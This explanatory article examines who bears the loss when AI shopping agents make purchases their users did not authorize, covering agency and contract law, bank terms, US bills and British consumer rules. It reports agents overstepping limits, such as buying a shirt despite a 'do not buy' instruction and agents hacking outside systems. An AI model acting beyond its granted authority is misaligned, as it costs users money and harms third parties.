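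The *Restatement* says a computer program can't be a principal or an agent. It treats the program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions unexpectedly. In August 2026, a federal appeals court took a similar view of hacking law, ruling that a person, not the agentic tool, does the "accessing", according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026). Techdirt adds that the hard part is determining which person.

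Contract law reaches much the same result without calling software an agent in the full legal sense. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent". Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. A householder could argue that an order they expressly forbade isn't attributable to them. The shop would answer that the householder chose the agent and gave it the login.

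The uniform act does let people undo some mistakes made when dealing with an automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. This rule helps someone who types 11 shirts instead of one, but it fits badly when the buyer's own software made the mistake, particularly if the agent clicked through a confirmation page at checkout. The drafters foresaw in 1999 that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

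In the best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, as Cross also recounts, but the tribunal rejected this. The same reasoning would make householders liable for what their shopping agents do. But Air Canada ran the website and could correct what its chatbot told people, whereas a householder can't fix a model that makes a purchase despite the instruction "do not buy".

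### What legal scholars propose to do with agency law

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues against applying agency law directly to AI agents, though some scholars want the law to treat them much like human agents. The incentives and penalties that discipline people don't work on software. Desai and Riedl propose using agency law as a specification, a list of harms that engineers should design systems to avoid. A shop's programming interface can then partly replace legal limits on an agent's authority by refusing any request outside the actions it allows.

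This is persuasive in the case of the shirt, because an interface that let the agent search but not order would have prevented the dispute. It is less helpful for deciding who pays when the interface allowed the order. Desai and Riedl also want systems to explain their actions, including before taking them, so that users can prevent mistakes as well as reverse them.

Kolt finds agency law useful for identifying problems, such as an agent that has information its principal lacks or has too much discretion. The usual ways to control an employee, such as bonuses, supervision and lawsuits, are weaker against software and may fail when an agent acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt concludes that society needs new technical and legal systems, including rules on liability.

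### Whether a narrower permission helps in a dispute

A limit can improve the householder's legal position if the shop or bank knows about it. Apparent authority depends on what the other party could reasonably believe, so a private instruction to the agent doesn't affect it. But a shop can't reasonably believe that an agent may buy when the shop's own system lists the agent as search-only.

| Arrangement | Likely effect on who pays | Effect on the evidence |
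|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Poor for the householder, who gave the agent full access | The service sees only the householder |
| Scoped token | Helps if the purchase fell outside the scope, but not if the token allowed buying | Can show which agent acted and what the service had allowed |
| Capped sub-account | Little change below the cap; a stronger claim if the bank let the agent exceed it | Separates the agent's payments from the household's |
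| Signed mandate | Helps if a company ignored a condition, but can hurt if the purchase met them all | Shows the exact conditions and whether anyone altered them |

The sub-account mainly reduces the amount in dispute. It also helps under Regulation E, because if the agent takes money from the main account, the householder can say that they furnished access only to the sub-account.

A mandate can help or hurt the person who signed it. If the householder signed a condition of "no purchase", they should easily win a dispute with a shop that had agreed to check it. But if they misread the screen and sign "one shirt, up to $30", the shop has better proof of consent than an ordinary login would provide. The signed $5,000 budget for the family holiday creates the same problem.

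Delegation helps the user most when an agent breaks a limit that someone else should have enforced. If the agent stays within the limit but misjudges what the user wanted, better records may show what happened and still leave the user with no one to recover the money from.

### What companies and officials say

Companies have mostly tried to put the loss on somebody else. In November 2026, Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Federal law voids terms that waive a customer's rights under Regulation E, so Wells Fargo must still refund any payment that counts as unauthorized. Its terms are likely to matter more in disputes where the law is unclear, and they may discourage some customers from complaining.

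PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reported that a group of global banks had warned in September about the safety risks of shopping through agents. Banks have a legitimate complaint, because they may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

Target treats purchases by an authorized agent as the customer's own. The card networks prefer to keep agent purchases within the system they already run, and Visa has said it will handle refunds for purchases through ChatGPT. Wagman says OpenAI's Wallet terms preserve existing card dispute rights. Those rights protect users better when a parcel never arrives than when the agent buys something they didn't want.

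A New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that AI developers shouldn't be exempt from liability for what their systems do, according to Cross. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026), which offers consumer guidance, describes the legal protections as murky.

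### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. The bill would make agent operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

One proposal would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Prosecutors currently have to show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that this is difficult when no employee told the agent to break in. One lawyer Johnson interviewed thinks a company can no longer plead ignorance once its agents have broken in several times, but a former Justice Department official would not bring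 a case under the present wording.

A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out the proposed rules:

- An operator would be liable for knowing that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against hacking, if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of it.
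- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

The developer's rule is close to what a disappointed shopper might want, because it depends on whether the company took reasonable precautions. But the bill concerns hacking. An agent that orders a shirt through an account it was allowed to use hasn't obviously hacked anything, so the householder wouldn't get the $28 back.

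Two other proposals could come closer. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act to help third parties sue companies that develop AI. The AI LEAD Act, a separate Senate bill whose text appears on congress.wiki, has sections on the liability of developers and deployers for harm to consumers, and another on unconscionable limits to liability. A rule on such limits might restrict terms that leave users with every loss.

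### How British law would treat the same purchases

A British householder could usually return the shirt without having to prove what the agent was told. The Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 let people cancel most online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods, for any reason. The shop refunds the price and standard delivery, though the buyer may have to pay the return postage. The United States has no general equivalent for online shopping.

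The right doesn't cover some things an agent might buy, including fresh food, flights, and hotel rooms for particular dates.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, who bears the loss from a payment depends on whether the payer consented to it. The bank has to prove consent, and showing that someone used the right password isn't necessarily enough. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, but a customer who was grossly negligent with their login can lose this protection. It is uncertain whether sharing a password with an AI agent is grossly negligent.

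Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending money, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. This could help with the forged electricity bill, but the rules assume that the fraudster deceived a consumer, and a bank might object that this one deceived only the software.

### Three ways to allocate the loss

Wagman suggests deciding in advance who pays, for example by asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In the shirt example, that is the agent's maker, which had the instruction and controlled the software. If a shop ignored a search-only permission, the shop would be the better choice to bear the loss.

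Such a rule might cost little. If a maker had to refund one purchase in 1,000 and the average refund was $50, refunds would cost it five cents per purchase. Wagman argues that companies can price and insure a risk once they know who bears it.

In many cases, it isn't obvious who could most easily have prevented the mistake. When a user types "sort out flights for half-term" and the agent picks the wrong week, the user could have given dates and the agent could have asked. For a small purchase, such as a $28 shirt, investigating who was better placed to prevent the mistake might cost more than the item. Small claims would need a simple presumption, such as that the agent's maker owes a refund whenever its own record contains a clear instruction that the agent broke. Users might then take less care, or lie about what they had asked for, although the record would expose most of the lies.

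A second model comes from chip cards. When the US card networks changed their rules in 2015, the party that hadn't adopted chip technology became responsible for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave shops a strong reason to buy new terminals. A similar rule for agents could place the loss on a shop that didn't check mandates, or on an agent maker that didn't supply them.

But whether a terminal can read a chip is a plain fact, and a chip makes a card much harder to copy, while a mandate doesn't make an agent better at choosing hotels. Even if every company adopted the standard, the family would still have flights for the wrong weekend, and there would be no company to charge for failing to adopt it. The rule could also burden small shops, and some would find it cheaper to refuse agents.

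The third proposal is a duty of loyalty. Senator Warner wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, whom the law requires to put someone else's interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Senator Warner's office (2026) lists this duty in its summary of the AI AGENT Act, along with strict limits on commercial use of the user's data. Desai and Riedl find that current practice neglects conflicts of interest, so they would have developers train models to be loyal.

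A duty of loyalty works well against an agent that picks a hotel because the hotel paid the agent's maker. It doesn't fit the shirt purchase, because that agent may have had no conflict of interest and simply made a mistake. Human agents owe separate duties to take care and to stay within their actual authority, and the shirt-buying agent broke the second. A law modeled on agency would need to include that duty and make a company answerable for the breach. Someone running an open-source agent on their own computer might still have no company to claim against.

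Wagman doubts the industry will settle any of this through its own standards, because every company involved would prefer that another company bear the loss. The terms Google, Target and Wells Fargo have written so far support that view.
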